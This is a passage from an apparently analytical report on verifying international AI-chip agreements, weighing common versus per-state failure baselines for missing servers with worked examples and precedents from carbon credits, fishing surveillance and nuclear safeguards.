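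Operators can remove most of the effects of heat and humidity by spending more on cooling. In 2016, Manousakis and colleagues estimated the construction cost of free cooling at $0.70 per watt of computing equipment, against $2.80 for a sealed building with cooling towers and backup chillers. For an AI server that draws 10 kilowatts, the sealed building would cost $21,000 more to build and, at their electricity price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, about $430 a year more to run. The running cost assumes that the chillers run only one-eighth of the year. They would run far more often in a hot, humid country, and if the site needed them all year, the extra electricity could cost about $3,600 a year per server.

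Accepting the extra failures made financial sense for Microsoft. A replacement disk cost about $100, and free cooling cut cooling-related costs over 20 years by 74 percent compared with chillers, even with the replacement disks included. An AI operator with expensive chips has a strong incentive to protect them from the climate. If a server costs $500,000, the $21,000 for a sealed building is about 4 percent of its price. Losing an extra 1 percent of the hardware to corrosion each year would cost $25,000 per server over five years, slightly more than the sealed building and its extra electricity in a mild climate.

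Filters only partly solve the problem of polluted air. Supermicro's *General Data Center Environmental Specifications* requires operators to filter both the air entering the building and the air already inside, and to meet the same corrosion limits for copper and silver. Ordinary filters catch dust but let most gases through, so a site with sulfurous air also needs chemical filters, which operators must replace when they are used up. Taking in less outdoor air also helps. ASHRAE warns that allowing a wider range of temperature and humidity can increase the risk from gases and dust.

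Refrigeration is vulnerable because it needs electricity. IBM's chart of an air-cooling unit failure shows the air at the servers exceeding the allowable temperature within minutes. Servers normally shut down if they get too hot, so a cooling failure could stop a whole room of working chips even if batteries were still powering them.

Operators can do little about neutrons and don't usually try to block them. Protection depends mainly on the error correction that the chipmaker designs into the hardware, so operators in Mexico City and Oakland get the same protection if they buy the same chips. An operator that has to use a less mature design may have weaker error correction, which would make altitude matter more.

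## Whether one baseline for all would be unfair

Two honest operators can have very different numbers of silent servers because of their parts, repairs, electricity or air. A verifier could still expect the same missing share from both. The argument that this would be unfair has five premises:

1. Honest operators have different base rates, for reasons that have nothing to do with evasion.
2. The verifier applies one baseline to all of them.
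3. Honest operators whose base rate is above the baseline come under suspicion.
4. Operators whose base rate is below the baseline can withdraw chips without exceeding it.
5. The differences are large enough to matter.

If all five premises hold, the verifier will suspect some honest states and overlook some dishonest ones. Several authors discuss parts of this argument, but no published work on AI verification seems to make all of it, so the premises are reconstructed here.

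### What verification authors say about false alarms

Baker and colleagues discuss false alarms most directly. They assess each verification mechanism partly by how often it would raise a false alarm, consider how legitimate variation or randomness might trigger one, and describe what a verifier could do with ambiguous evidence. They don't seem to consider that the same mechanism might raise more false alarms in one state than in another.

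Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want verification to provide "early and reliable warning signs". By "reliable" they mean the verifier would be very likely to detect a violation. That definition leaves out false alarms, so a method that flagged every state every day would meet it. They do suggest future work on proportionate responses, and would respond less strongly to small-scale chip smuggling than to an unauthorized training run.

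*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals by whether they keep monitored facilities compliant, bring new chips under control or find hidden ones. No category covers false alarms or an allowance for broken hardware. The paper also leaves out legal and sovereignty disputes, which a state that felt unfairly accused would probably raise.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI versions of 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. One is a hardware inventory report, in which operators would list their chips, processors, memory and other equipment. The IAEA uses inventory lists to look for lost or diverted nuclear material. An AI verifier would similarly have to tell broken chips from diverted ones, but Krawec's proposed list has no separate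 entry for failed hardware.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the problem. It proposes a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center, so that a verifier could later check the operator's account of its work. Since an operator can control when its hardware "fails", the paper suggests screening for suspicious failure rates. Its example uses one public figure of about 50,000 chip-hours per failure, or about 96 failures a day for 200,000 chips.

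With eight chips per server, 96 failures a day among 200,000 chips is 3.8 failures per 1,000 server-days. Meta's Llama 3 training run had the same interruption rate, so the figure of 96 probably comes from there. At the rates of Meta's RSC-2 and RSC-1 clusters, 200,000 chips would have about 58 or 163 failures a day. If a verifier treated 96 as normal, it might question an honest operator with 163 failures, while an operator with 58 could fake another 38 every day without exceeding the baseline.

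### Two states with 10,000 servers each

Suppose State A and State B have each registered 10,000 servers, and neither is cheating. A has 2.3 failures per 1,000 server-days and takes 3 days to repair a server. B has 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and takes 21 days. The failure rates come from Meta's RSC-2 and RSC-1 clusters, respectively, but the repair times are invented. The example also assumes that every failure takes a whole server offline.

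The formula rR / (1 + rR) gives about 69 missing servers for A at a typical moment and about 1,201 for B. If the verifier uses a baseline of 400 missing servers for both states, it will suspect B at every check, although B is honest. A can withdraw about 331 servers, with 2,648 chips, before it reaches the baseline.

The verifier could raise the baseline to 1,201 to accommodate B, though B would still exceed it about half the time because the number of broken servers fluctuates. A could then withdraw about 1,132 servers, with roughly 9,100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. If A's chips were H100s, it could put all the withdrawn chips in one data center just below that size.

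The next table shows how much of the difference comes from repairs.

| | 3-day repairs | 21-day repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 failures per 1,000 server-days | 69 missing | 461 missing |
| 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days | 191 missing | 1,201 missing |

Both states would be well below 400 with 3-day repairs and above it with 21-day repairs, even though one state's servers fail almost three times as often as the other's. So in this example, repair time determines whether the verifier suspects a state.

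The assumption that every failure silences a server may also overstate the gap. If nine in ten failures ended with a quick reset and the rest took 3 or 21 days to repair, A would have about 7 servers missing and B about 135. B would still have nearly 20 times as many as A, but a baseline of 400 would no longer flag it.

### How well the evidence supports each premise

The best-supported premise of the unfairness argument is that honest base rates differ. Failure rates differed by a factor of 2.8 even between Meta's two sister clusters, and Microsoft cut its repair time on a new type of chip from 116 hours to 12. No arms-control verifier was counting missing servers at either company, so neither had a reason to fake failures to deceive one. The evidence for states is much weaker, because nobody has published a failure rate or an average repair time for a whole country's AI chips.

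A verifier could also create differences between honest states by accident. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors might return to a data center when its operator needs to replace failed hardware. Suppose a repaired server couldn't rejoin the register until inspectors made their monthly visit. The average wait would be about 15 days, and State A's missing servers would rise from 69 to about 398. If inspectors visited some countries every week and others every month, the schedule would affect which honest states exceeded the baseline.

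No treaty exists yet, so it is unknown whether a verifier would apply one baseline to all operators and states. But this could easily happen by default if the system's designers needed an expected failure rate and used the best-known published figure.

The arithmetic implies that an honest operator can exceed a common baseline. If the verifier treats the excess as a violation, the operator plainly comes under suspicion, but if the verifier only asks for maintenance records, the harm may be small.

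A single baseline would also let operators with low base rates withdraw some chips without exceeding it, but they might not be able to use the whole margin. A power meter or a whistleblower could expose a diversion even if the share of missing chips stayed below the baseline. An operator that had used the whole margin would also exceed the baseline as soon as a bad batch of parts began to fail.

The room matters more when a violation requires fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fall in the number required wouldn't by itself weaken the monitoring of declared facilities, because the verifier monitors every chip individually. That is reasonable for the system they have in mind, which has inspectors and cameras on site, but less convincing if the verifier tolerates some missing chips. Room for 331 servers hardly matters if a violation takes 10,000, but it would be enough for an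 entire violation that took 300.

The claim that the differences are large enough to matter has the weakest evidence. Published failure rates vary by a factor of about 10, but much of that comes from differences in what operators count. It is plausible that repairs take 3 days in states with easy access to parts and 21 days in states without it, but nobody has measured this. State B exceeds a baseline of 400 only if its repairs take more than about 6.4 days on average, and an operator near the Shenzhen repair firms might repair hardware faster than that.

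What counts as "large enough" is also partly a political question. Harack and colleagues write that if a perfect system covered only 80 percent of a state's hardware, how much this should concern a verifier would depend on the political reasons for the agreement. State B's broken servers alone would leave 12 percent of its hardware unobserved at any time. A verifier that could accept a 20 percent gap might not need to worry about B, but one that had to find a few hundred hidden chips would have to worry about both states.

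### Three meanings of fairness

The disagreement about a common baseline is partly about what "fair" means. A state might reasonably ask for any of these:

- **The same line for all.** The verifier becomes suspicious at the same missing share in every state.
- **The same chance of false accusation.** An honest state is no more likely than any other honest state to exceed its line.
- **The same chance of detection.** If two states each hide the same number of servers, the verifier is equally likely to notice.

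In the example, setting the same line for every state conflicts with both of the others. At a line of 400, honest B exceeds it at every check, while honest A almost never does. If each state hid 50 servers, A would have about 118 missing and still be below the line. B would exceed the line, but it would have done so without hiding any, so the verifier would learn nothing about the hidden servers.

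The verifier could give each state its own line, but it still couldn't satisfy all three demands. The number of broken servers varies by chance from day to day, and it varies more in B because more of B's servers are broken. If failures are independent, then 95 percent of the time A's count stays within about 16 of its average and B's within about 64. Fifty hidden servers would therefore stand out in A but could fall within the normal variation in B.

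The table compares three ways of drawing the lines. The percentages show how often each state would exceed its line at a single check.

| What the verifier keeps equal | Lines for A and B | Honest A | Honest B | A hiding 50 servers | B hiding 50 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line | 400 and 400 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| The chance of false accusation | 95 and 1,300 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Over 99% | About 4% |
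| The chance of detection | 99 and 1,170 | Under 0.1% | About 83% | 99% | 99% |

If honest states must all have the same small chance of exceeding their lines, the verifier will almost always notice 50 hidden servers in A but usually miss them in B. To notice them equally often in both, it has to set B's line below B's honest average, and an honest B will then exceed that line at more than four checks in five. This conflict mostly disappears if the verifier only needs to detect diversions of several hundred servers, because that many extra missing servers would be noticeable even in B.

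Failures are less regular in practice than in the table. If B's failure rate varied as much as RSC-1's did, from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days, and stayed at each extreme long enough for the number of servers under repair to level off, its missing servers would range from about 500 to 2,700. Even a threshold set for B alone would then produce frequent false alarms or miss large diversions.

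Nuclear inspectors give some weight to equal detection across states. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that IAEA safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. Tiny diversions, such as those in Yugoslavia and South Korea, were far below that amount. An AI agreement could similarly base the number of missing chips it tolerates on how many would make a violation dangerous. In a state like B, the number of chips that have genuinely failed might exceed that limit.

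### The case for one baseline

A common baseline still has advantages, the most important of which is probably equal legal treatment. States are often reluctant to sign an agreement that gives a rival more freedom. If the verifier officially allowed B to have 1,201 missing servers, A might see this as permission for B to hide 9,600 chips. B might also object, because its larger allowance would amount to a public statement that it can't keep its equipment running.

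Past arms-control treaties gave the parties equal numbers. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. An earlier treaty, START I, had a rule more like a failure allowance. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, START I banned countries from concealing missile-test data but allowed 11 exceptions a year. However, the two governments could plan how to use those exceptions, while an operator can't choose how many power supplies will break.

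Equal legal treatment also doesn't require a verifier to behave identically everywhere. The IAEA inspects some states less often once it is confident that they have no undeclared nuclear facilities. Any state that accepts the necessary rules can try to earn this treatment, so the same rule applies to all. Chemical-weapons inspectors likewise adjust how intensively they inspect to the perceived risk, using three lists of chemicals. These precedents weaken the claim that equality requires one number, but in both cases inspectors vary how much they check, not how much material may go missing.

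One baseline is also simple. An official with no knowledge of hardware can see whether 500 is more than 400, and both governments can check the result. If each state had its own figure, the verifier would have to defend its estimates of local repair times and failure rates, which would be hard without the operators' maintenance logs. Some operators would consider those logs commercially sensitive, and a military operator might refuse to share them.

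With a common figure, negotiators would have to bargain over only one allowance. If each state had its own, every state would have a reason to exaggerate its breakdowns, and a powerful one might get a generous allowance because of its influence, not its hardware. Harack and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union needed years of detailed negotiations to reach fairly high certainty about compliance with their 1987 missile treaty, which had a narrow focus. Negotiating a separate failure allowance for each country could add a lot of work to an AI agreement.

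Finally, a strict baseline would encourage operators to maintain their equipment. State B could get below 400 by cutting its average repair time to six days, even if its servers became no more reliable. It could hire more technicians, keep spares on site and find the servers that repeatedly fail. Having fewer broken servers would also benefit other states, because hidden servers would be easier to notice.

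This last argument is weaker when the operator can't fix the cause. If B's repairs take 21 days because export controls keep out replacement parts, a stricter baseline won't speed up the repairs. Such a baseline would be especially hard to defend if the states that imposed the export controls also helped set it. The pressure could also lead an operator to keep a faulty server running just so that it continues to report.

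A common baseline is therefore easiest to defend when operators can meet it at reasonable cost and it is high enough to cover most honest operators. In the example, those conditions conflict with the need to limit A. The verifier would have to set the threshold at about 1,300 for false alarms to be rare in B, which would leave A with room for more than 1,200 servers.

### If exceeding the baseline only leads to questions

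A defender of one baseline could reply that the excess is a reason to investigate, not proof of guilt. If the verifier just asks B why 1,201 servers are missing and accepts a good answer, the verifier has inconvenienced B but not treated it unfairly.

Baker and colleagues describe responses of this kind. The verifier could first ask for clarification, then investigate a particular organization or facility, and then use more intrusive methods than usual. In extreme cases it could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. The enforcing parties could also impose partial penalties, so that a state couldn't commit a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones.

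Questions can be useful even when a state is willing to lie. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. An operator that falsely claimed 300 breakdowns would need matching repair tickets and parts orders, and would have to keep the story consistent as new servers failed.

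The verifier could also visit and ask to see some of the missing servers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives a formula for the number of items to examine:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of items, M is the number in violation, and p is the desired chance of picking at least one of those. If B had really hidden 300 of its 1,201 missing servers, inspectors who asked to see about eight of the 1,201, chosen at random, would have a 90 percent chance of asking for a hidden one, which B could not show them. If B had hidden only 30, they would need to ask for about 91 to have the same chance.

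For large diversions, then, the extra burden on an honest B could be as small as showing inspectors a few broken servers. That is a strong reply to the worry about false accusations. The reply is weaker if the servers have gone to a repair firm or technicians have stripped them for parts, because an honest operator might then be unable to show them to inspectors.

Some unfairness would remain even if State B could show every server. Baker and colleagues see the burden of an investigation as useful because it encourages the inspected party to be careful. But State B would exceed a baseline of 400 every day, so it could be under investigation permanently. It would have to keep staff available for inspectors and risk exposing secrets that State A could protect. The IAEA's response to some ambiguous findings is to take a new inventory of a whole nuclear facility, which is slow and expensive.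 A data center that had to do this every month might lose more working time to inspections than to broken chips.

A visit can also imply suspicion. Under its standard agreements, the IAEA can request a special inspection if its other information is insufficient. It rarely does, because states have come to expect such an inspection only when there is already credible evidence of a violation. It did not carry one out after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria. If visits to data centers acquired the same reputation, the verifier might hesitate to request one, and an honest state might feel accused by a request. Routine visits to every state would carry less stigma, but they would cost more and make the baseline less important.

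The unfairness grows as the responses become harsher. If the enforcing parties penalized B for only 1 percent of the checks at which it exceeded the baseline, an honest B would still receive three or four penalties a year with daily checks. A precautionary pause would be worse, since B would have to switch off its working servers when too many others were broken.

The verifier may also get used to the alarm and stop asking if B exceeds the common baseline every day and gives a satisfactory explanation every time. B would then have its own, higher baseline in practice, but nobody would have written it down or held the negotiations that might have kept it reasonable.

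Asking questions also wouldn't help with State A, because the verifier has no reason to question a state below the baseline. A could withdraw 331 servers and never have to explain where they went. This would disadvantage the other states that kept to the agreement, and B, which would be answering questions about its broken servers while A ran its hidden ones.

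## Separate baselines and the objections to them

A verifier could avoid questioning an honest State B every day by giving each operator or state its own baseline. It could calculate the baseline from declared traits such as chip age, from the operator's own history, or from a mix of that history and a group average. It could also require repairs within a fixed time, supply the parts, and make no allowance for slower repairs. Nobody seems to have tried any of this on AI chips, so the best evidence about what might go wrong comes from fishing vessels, carbon credits and nuclear material.

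### Baselines from declared traits

Car insurers base premiums on the driver's age and the model of the car, and a verifier could set expected failure rates for servers in a similar way. With invented numbers, it might start from 4 failures per 1,000 server-days, multiply by 1.5 for servers more than five years old, and multiply by 1.4 for hot sites. The expected rate for old servers at a hot site would then be 8.4 failures per 1,000 server-days. If repairs took ten days, the verifier would expect 7.7 percent of those servers to be missing, compared with 3.8 percent of newer servers at a cool site.

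Operators would find it hard to lie about many of these traits. Attestation identifies each chip, the manufacturer knows when the chip left the factory, and an inspector can leave a thermometer in the data hall. Few operators would overheat expensive hardware to get a larger allowance.

Traits predict failures poorly. A table of traits would have given Meta's two sister clusters almost the same baseline, although one had 2.8 times the failure rate of the other. The multipliers would also be partly guesswork, especially the one for age.

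Using traits to correct for innocent silences works better when the verifier can measure those silences itself. Many fishing vessels carry a transponder for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their position to prevent collisions. Crews can switch it off to hide illegal fishing. However, Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern* explains that gaps in the signals can also occur because satellites and receivers on land miss some messages.

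Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, used rules to identify gaps in vessels' position messages that crews had probably caused on purpose. They mapped hidden activity only where satellite reception was good enough to record more than 10 positions a day. From 3.7 billion messages sent between 2017 and 2019, they identified 55,368 suspected deliberate gaps more than 50 nautical miles from shore. These gaps hid between 3.2 and 6.0 percent of the vessels' activity. The lower figure counts at most two weeks of each gap, so a few very long gaps account for nearly half of the higher figure.

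A verifier could place its own test devices in several countries and record how many of their messages fail to arrive. It could then correct for bad networks without asking any operator for data. This wouldn't help with hardware breakdowns, since the test devices can't show how often an operator's servers fail.

The fishing study also shows why national averages should not be read as evidence of guilt. Up to 8.3 percent of American vessels' activity was hidden, compared with up to 5.4 percent for Chinese vessels. But one cluster of American cases was off Alaska, in one of the world's most closely managed fisheries. Welch and colleagues think crews there were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors, and American authorities could still follow them through a separate tracking system. Tuna vessels often stopped transmitting their positions in waters with many pirates.

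### Discrimination and smuggled chips

A state held to a stricter baseline than its neighbor may call the difference discrimination. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes pressure to limit partiality in past nuclear arms-control talks. The IAEA faced a similar objection in the early 2010s over its "state-level concept", under which it plans inspections around a state's whole nuclear program and circumstances instead of applying the same checklist to each type of facility. Russia and some other governments objected that judgments about individual states could be subjective or political. The IAEA replied that it would use the approach for all states and rely on objective factors.

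A verifier of AI chips could give much the same answer by publishing one formula, so that two states with the same chips, air and electricity would get the same baseline. That answer is reasonable for traits like temperature, but weaker for a trait like "cannot buy parts from the maker", which mostly describes states under American export controls. Such a state could fairly object that its rivals had cut off its supply of parts and then written its poor repairs into a treaty.

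The same trait raises the problem of smuggled chips. In the earlier example of an operator with 1,250 servers, waiting 60 days for parts instead of 3 raised the number of missing servers by about 17. If smuggled chips have the longer wait, an accurate baseline would allow an operator that had bought them about 17 more missing servers. Governments that restrict exports would see this as a reward for smuggling.

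They would have a point, but refusing the allowance could be worse. The verifier would get false alarms from a site where every chip was present. The operator would also have a reason to leave smuggled chips off the register, and an unregistered chip is much harder to find than a registered one that is waiting for a part. One compromise would be to limit the allowance to smuggled chips that operators register before a fixed date. Chips smuggled later would get the ordinary baseline, although their owners would have little reason to register them.

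### Baselines from an operator's own history

The verifier could measure an operator's base rate instead of predicting it, for example by counting missing servers for 90 days and using the average as the baseline. That would capture the effects of skill, spare parts, electricity and air without anyone having to explain them. It would also have distinguished between Meta's two clusters.

The main objection is that an operator can inflate its apparent failure rate while the verifier is measuring the baseline, without breaking any hardware. For example, it could block reports from 20 healthy servers for 90 days while still using them for ordinary work. The baseline would then count those servers as failures, and the operator could later move all 160 of their chips to a secret site without exceeding it.

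A state like B could also gain room for about 1,010 servers by actually letting its repairs slow from 3 days to 21 during the 90-day measurement, then quietly speeding them up again. Inspectors who checked its broken servers during that period would find that every one was really broken.

### Inflated baselines in the HFC-23 carbon-credit scheme

A carbon-credit scheme shows that this worry is realistic. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, projects in developing countries earned credits for reducing emissions and sold them to polluters in richer countries. Some of the projects were at factories that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant, and produced HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, as waste. Destroying one ton of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, according to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development Mechanism*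 (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016).

The regulators set a baseline for each factory from its past production, and the baseline limited how many credits the factory could earn in a year. They announced the program in 2003 but used production data through 2004. Managers therefore had a year or more in which producing extra waste gas would raise their future income.

Munnings and colleagues cite earlier evidence that factories increased their waste gas in this period, either by making more refrigerant or by letting more waste form per ton. The evidence is not conclusive, since demand for the refrigerant was also growing. In their model, baselines based on the factories' actual data allowed credits for about 41,500 tons of HFC-23 between 2006 and 2013. If production had grown at the normal rates Munnings and colleagues estimated, the total would have been about 36,400 to 38,000 tons, so the actual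 data raised the credits by roughly 9 to 14 percent. Inflating State B's baseline by the same percentages would make room for another 110 to 170 servers.

There is more direct evidence that factories responded to the credits once the scheme was running. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that the factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it.

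Something similar happened in Russia under another Kyoto scheme. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised their gas production to unprecedented levels. They did this because the credits could be worth more than it cost to destroy the gas, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

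### Cautious baselines and their cost

The CDM's regulators tried to guard against inflated baselines. They calculated each factory's baseline from its highest yearly production of refrigerant but its lowest ratio of waste gas to refrigerant, which they capped at 3 percent. They also excluded new factories and kept each baseline constant while the industry grew. As a result, some factories destroyed gas without earning credits for it.

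Munnings and colleagues estimate that this caution roughly canceled out the inflation. In their middle scenario, 12 projects in China and Mexico received undeserved credits for 5,926 tons of HFC-23 and destroyed 5,941 tons without credit. The result depends heavily on how much gas the factories would have produced without the scheme, which nobody can observe. Under other assumptions, the projects caused a large net increase or a large net reduction in emissions. The case is good evidence that an announced baseline period encourages manipulation, but much weaker evidence that the scheme as a whole did harm.

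A verifier could copy the cautious rule by setting each operator's baseline from its best month. On RSC-1, Meta's larger cluster, the failure rate in the best 30-day period was less than half the 11-month average. An honest operator with a similar record would exceed its baseline most of the time and come under suspicion, which is the problem separate baselines are supposed to solve. The carbon scheme could tolerate low baselines because destroying the gas was so cheap that a factory still made a profit with fewer credits.

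Munnings and colleagues also suggest not announcing a scheme while people can still change the data behind it. Governments might negotiate an AI agreement for years, so they could hardly keep it secret. But the verifier could ask for repair tickets, parts orders and warranty claims from before the talks began. An operator would have to forge many old records to inflate its failure rate, and suppliers who hold some of those records could contradict it.

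Old records also go out of date when an operator buys a new generation of chips. The operator then needs a new baseline, and every update is another chance to inflate it. Frequent updates can also hide gradual withdrawals. If the verifier recalculated State B's baseline every quarter from the latest counts, B could withdraw 50 servers a quarter, and withdrawals of that size would soon count as normal. After two years, B would have withdrawn 400 servers without a suspicious jump in any quarter.

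### Whether an allowance rewards neglect

Setting a baseline from an operator's own history gives careless operators a larger allowance than careful ones. It also penalizes improvement, because an operator that halves its repair time can expect a stricter baseline at the next update. The verifier could announce that it won't make allowances for neglect, but operators may not believe it.

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, explains why with a simple game. A developer is deciding whether to build a polluting plant that is worth building only if it earns credits. The board that issues credits would prefer that it not be built. Once the plant exists, however, the board can either issue credits, so that the developer installs equipment to destroy most of the pollution, or refuse and let all of it escape. Issuing credits does less damage. The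 developer foresees this and builds the plant, and emissions are higher than they would have been without the scheme.

In Calel's game, the board knows the true baseline from the start, so better measurement wouldn't help it. Repeating the game doesn't help either, because developers do best by always building. The board would have to make a binding commitment to refuse.

Suppose a verifier warns a state that neglected servers will count against it, and the state leaves 1,000 servers broken anyway. The verifier can either raise the baseline or treat a state that has hidden nothing as a violator, which might drive that state out of the agreement. If the state expects the verifier to give in, the warning won't lead to many repairs.

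Operators have more reason to behave well than Calel's developer, who suffers only a small part of the harm from the pollution. An operator that leaves a server broken loses all the work the server could have done. Neglect is therefore most tempting when servers are too old to be worth repairing, or when the operator wants a larger allowance so that it can hide something.

### Mixing an operator's history with the group average

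A short history can mislead even when nobody is cheating. If a ministry with 10 servers has 5 failures in 50 days, its observed rate is 10 per 1,000 server-days. That could be bad luck, because even at a true rate of 4 per 1,000, it would have 5 or more failures in 50 days about one time in 20.

Statisticians deal with this through partial pooling, which means mixing an operator's own rate with the average for its group. The more data the operator has, the more its own rate counts:

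baseline rate = w × (own rate) + (1 − w) × (group average)

w = T / (T + K)

Here T is the number of server-days the verifier has observed, and K equals m/s², where m is the group's average rate per server-day and s is the standard deviation of the operators' true rates. The more the operators' true rates differ, the smaller K is, and the more the verifier relies on each operator's own record instead of the group average.

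Suppose the group averages 4 failures per 1,000 server-days with a standard deviation of 2. Then m is 0.004, s is 0.002, and K is 1,000 server-days. The table applies the formula to three invented operators.

| Operator | Server-days | Failures | Own rate per 1,000 | Weight on own rate | Baseline rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry with 10 servers | 500 | 5 | 10 | 0.33 | 6.0 |
| University with 10 servers | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
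| Cloud company with 1,000 servers | 50,000 | 500 | 10 | 0.98 | 9.9 |

The ministry and the cloud company have the same recorded rate, but the cloud company has far more evidence for it. The university had no failures in 50 days but still gets an allowance for failures it will probably have later. The verifier could pool repair times in the same way.

Pooling also means that small operators gain less from inflating their failure counts. If the ministry doubled its reported failures to 10, its baseline would rise from 6.0 to 9.3, well below the 20 it would get from its own record alone. Pooling protects least against large operators, which could do the most damage. The cloud company would keep almost the full benefit of any inflation, and it has 100 times as many servers that it could hide.

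If a baseline group contained only one state's operators, the government could tell all of them to inflate their reported failures. A group that spans many states would be harder to manipulate, but it might average an operator beside a chip factory with one that waits months for parts.

The largest practical obstacle to separate baselines is that operators guard their failure data. From a cloud company's logs, customers could learn how often its service breaks, and competitors could learn how many chips it has. A chipmaker may not want to reveal how often its newest design fails, nor a military operator how much of its computing power is out of service.

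Operators might agree to give the verifier only totals, or to let it see the logs if it published nothing but the group average. Totals are much easier to fake than repair tickets with dates and serial numbers. The verifier could also use its own count of missing attestations instead of the operators' logs. But that count includes chips that are missing for any reason, so an operator that was already hiding 50 servers when counting began would get a baseline that includes them.

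### A repair standard with supplied parts

The other methods predict how many servers an operator will fail to repair. An agreement could instead require operators to return broken servers to service within, say, 7 days, and give them the parts to do it. State B's expected number of missing servers would then fall from 1,201 to about 435. State A already repairs its servers in 3 days, so it should keep its baseline of 69. If the verifier also assumed 7 days for A, about 90 more of A's servers could go missing without exceeding its baseline.

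In their paper on carbon credits, Munnings and colleagues favor paying directly for the equipment that destroys HFC-23, because a factory that is reimbursed only for its costs has no reason to produce extra gas. Calel's paper on the credits similarly suggests a multilateral fund if the board can't bind itself to refuse them. A fund for chips would pay for repairs, and states would no longer need a large allowance for slow repairs.

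It would also make neglect easier to recognize. An operator that has the part in stock but leaves the server broken for two months can no longer blame a parts shortage, which was its best excuse. The operator might still lack trained technicians, so the fund might have to pay for them too.

Munnings and colleagues point out a drawback of direct funding, which is that someone has to pay for it. If one in ten of B's failures needed a new chip, B would use about 2,300 chips a year, costing about $68 million at an assumed $30,000 each. Free parts could also make operators careless, so the fund might charge for them or limit how many each operator could have.

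Supplying spare chips is risky because an operator could falsely report a failure and receive an extra working chip. The supplier would have to require the dead chip back before or soon after sending the new one.

This method offers buyers of smuggled chips the most tangible leniency, because they would get official spare parts. The United States would have to change its export rules, which currently forbid exporters to send such parts. It might agree if the alternative were a state with hundreds of unexplained silent servers. It might also refuse, and the program would then exclude the states with the slowest repairs, which it was designed to include.

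### The smallest withdrawal a verifier could notice

Even if the verifier overcame all these problems and knew every state's base rate exactly, it couldn't make detection equally good everywhere, because the number of broken servers varies more by chance where more servers are broken.

If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the number of missing servers is √(Np(1 − p)), where N is the number of servers and p is the expected missing share. State A's expected missing share is 0.685 percent and State B's is 12.01 percent. With 10,000 servers each, their standard deviations are about 8.2 and 32.5 servers.

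Suppose the verifier accepts one false alarm in 1,000 checks and wants a 95 percent chance of detecting a withdrawal. For the false alarms, it has to draw the line 3.09 standard deviations above the average. For the detection rate, the withdrawal has to push the expected count another 1.645 standard deviations above that line. The smallest withdrawal it can reliably detect is therefore

(3.09 + 1.645) × √(Np(1 − p))

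This comes to about 39 servers (roughly 310 chips) in A and about 154 servers (roughly 1,230 chips) in B. Even when both states have a perfectly accurate baseline, B can hide about four times as many servers as A.

More checks would improve detection more in A than in B. A server that is broken in B on Monday will probably still be broken on Tuesday, so checking again the next day adds little information. In A, most of the broken servers are different ones by the end of the week. If the verifier averaged 90 days of daily checks and repair times varied randomly, the smallest excess it could reliably detect would fall to about 10 missing servers in A and 88 in B. The gap between the states would widen from fourfold to almost ninefold.

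These figures are the best case. Real failures come in clusters, because one bad driver update or power cut can stop many servers at once. The verifier's estimate of the base rate will also be somewhat wrong. If B's average repair time rose from 21 to 24 days, perhaps because of a customs delay, B would have about 150 more missing servers, nearly as many as the smallest withdrawal the verifier could detect.

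Nuclear inspections are a precedent for separate baselines. Inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material in a facility's records with the amount they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". No measurement is exact, so the IAEA judges this difference against the measurement error expected at that facility. The test is the same for everyone, but a plant that handles material in forms that are hard to measure can have a larger difference before it becomes suspicious.

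The precedent has the same weakness. In a hypothetical plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, roughly the amount someone might need for a bomb, is 8 kilograms. Inspectors can't close that gap with better statistics alone. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how they also check the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance. A verifier of AI chips would likewise need a way to look at the missing servers.

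### Counting broken chips as working

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that avoids failure baselines. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under Article V, broken and defective chips "continue to be treated as functional" until an international technical body has coordinated certification of their destruction, and an operator may not destroy a chip without oversight.

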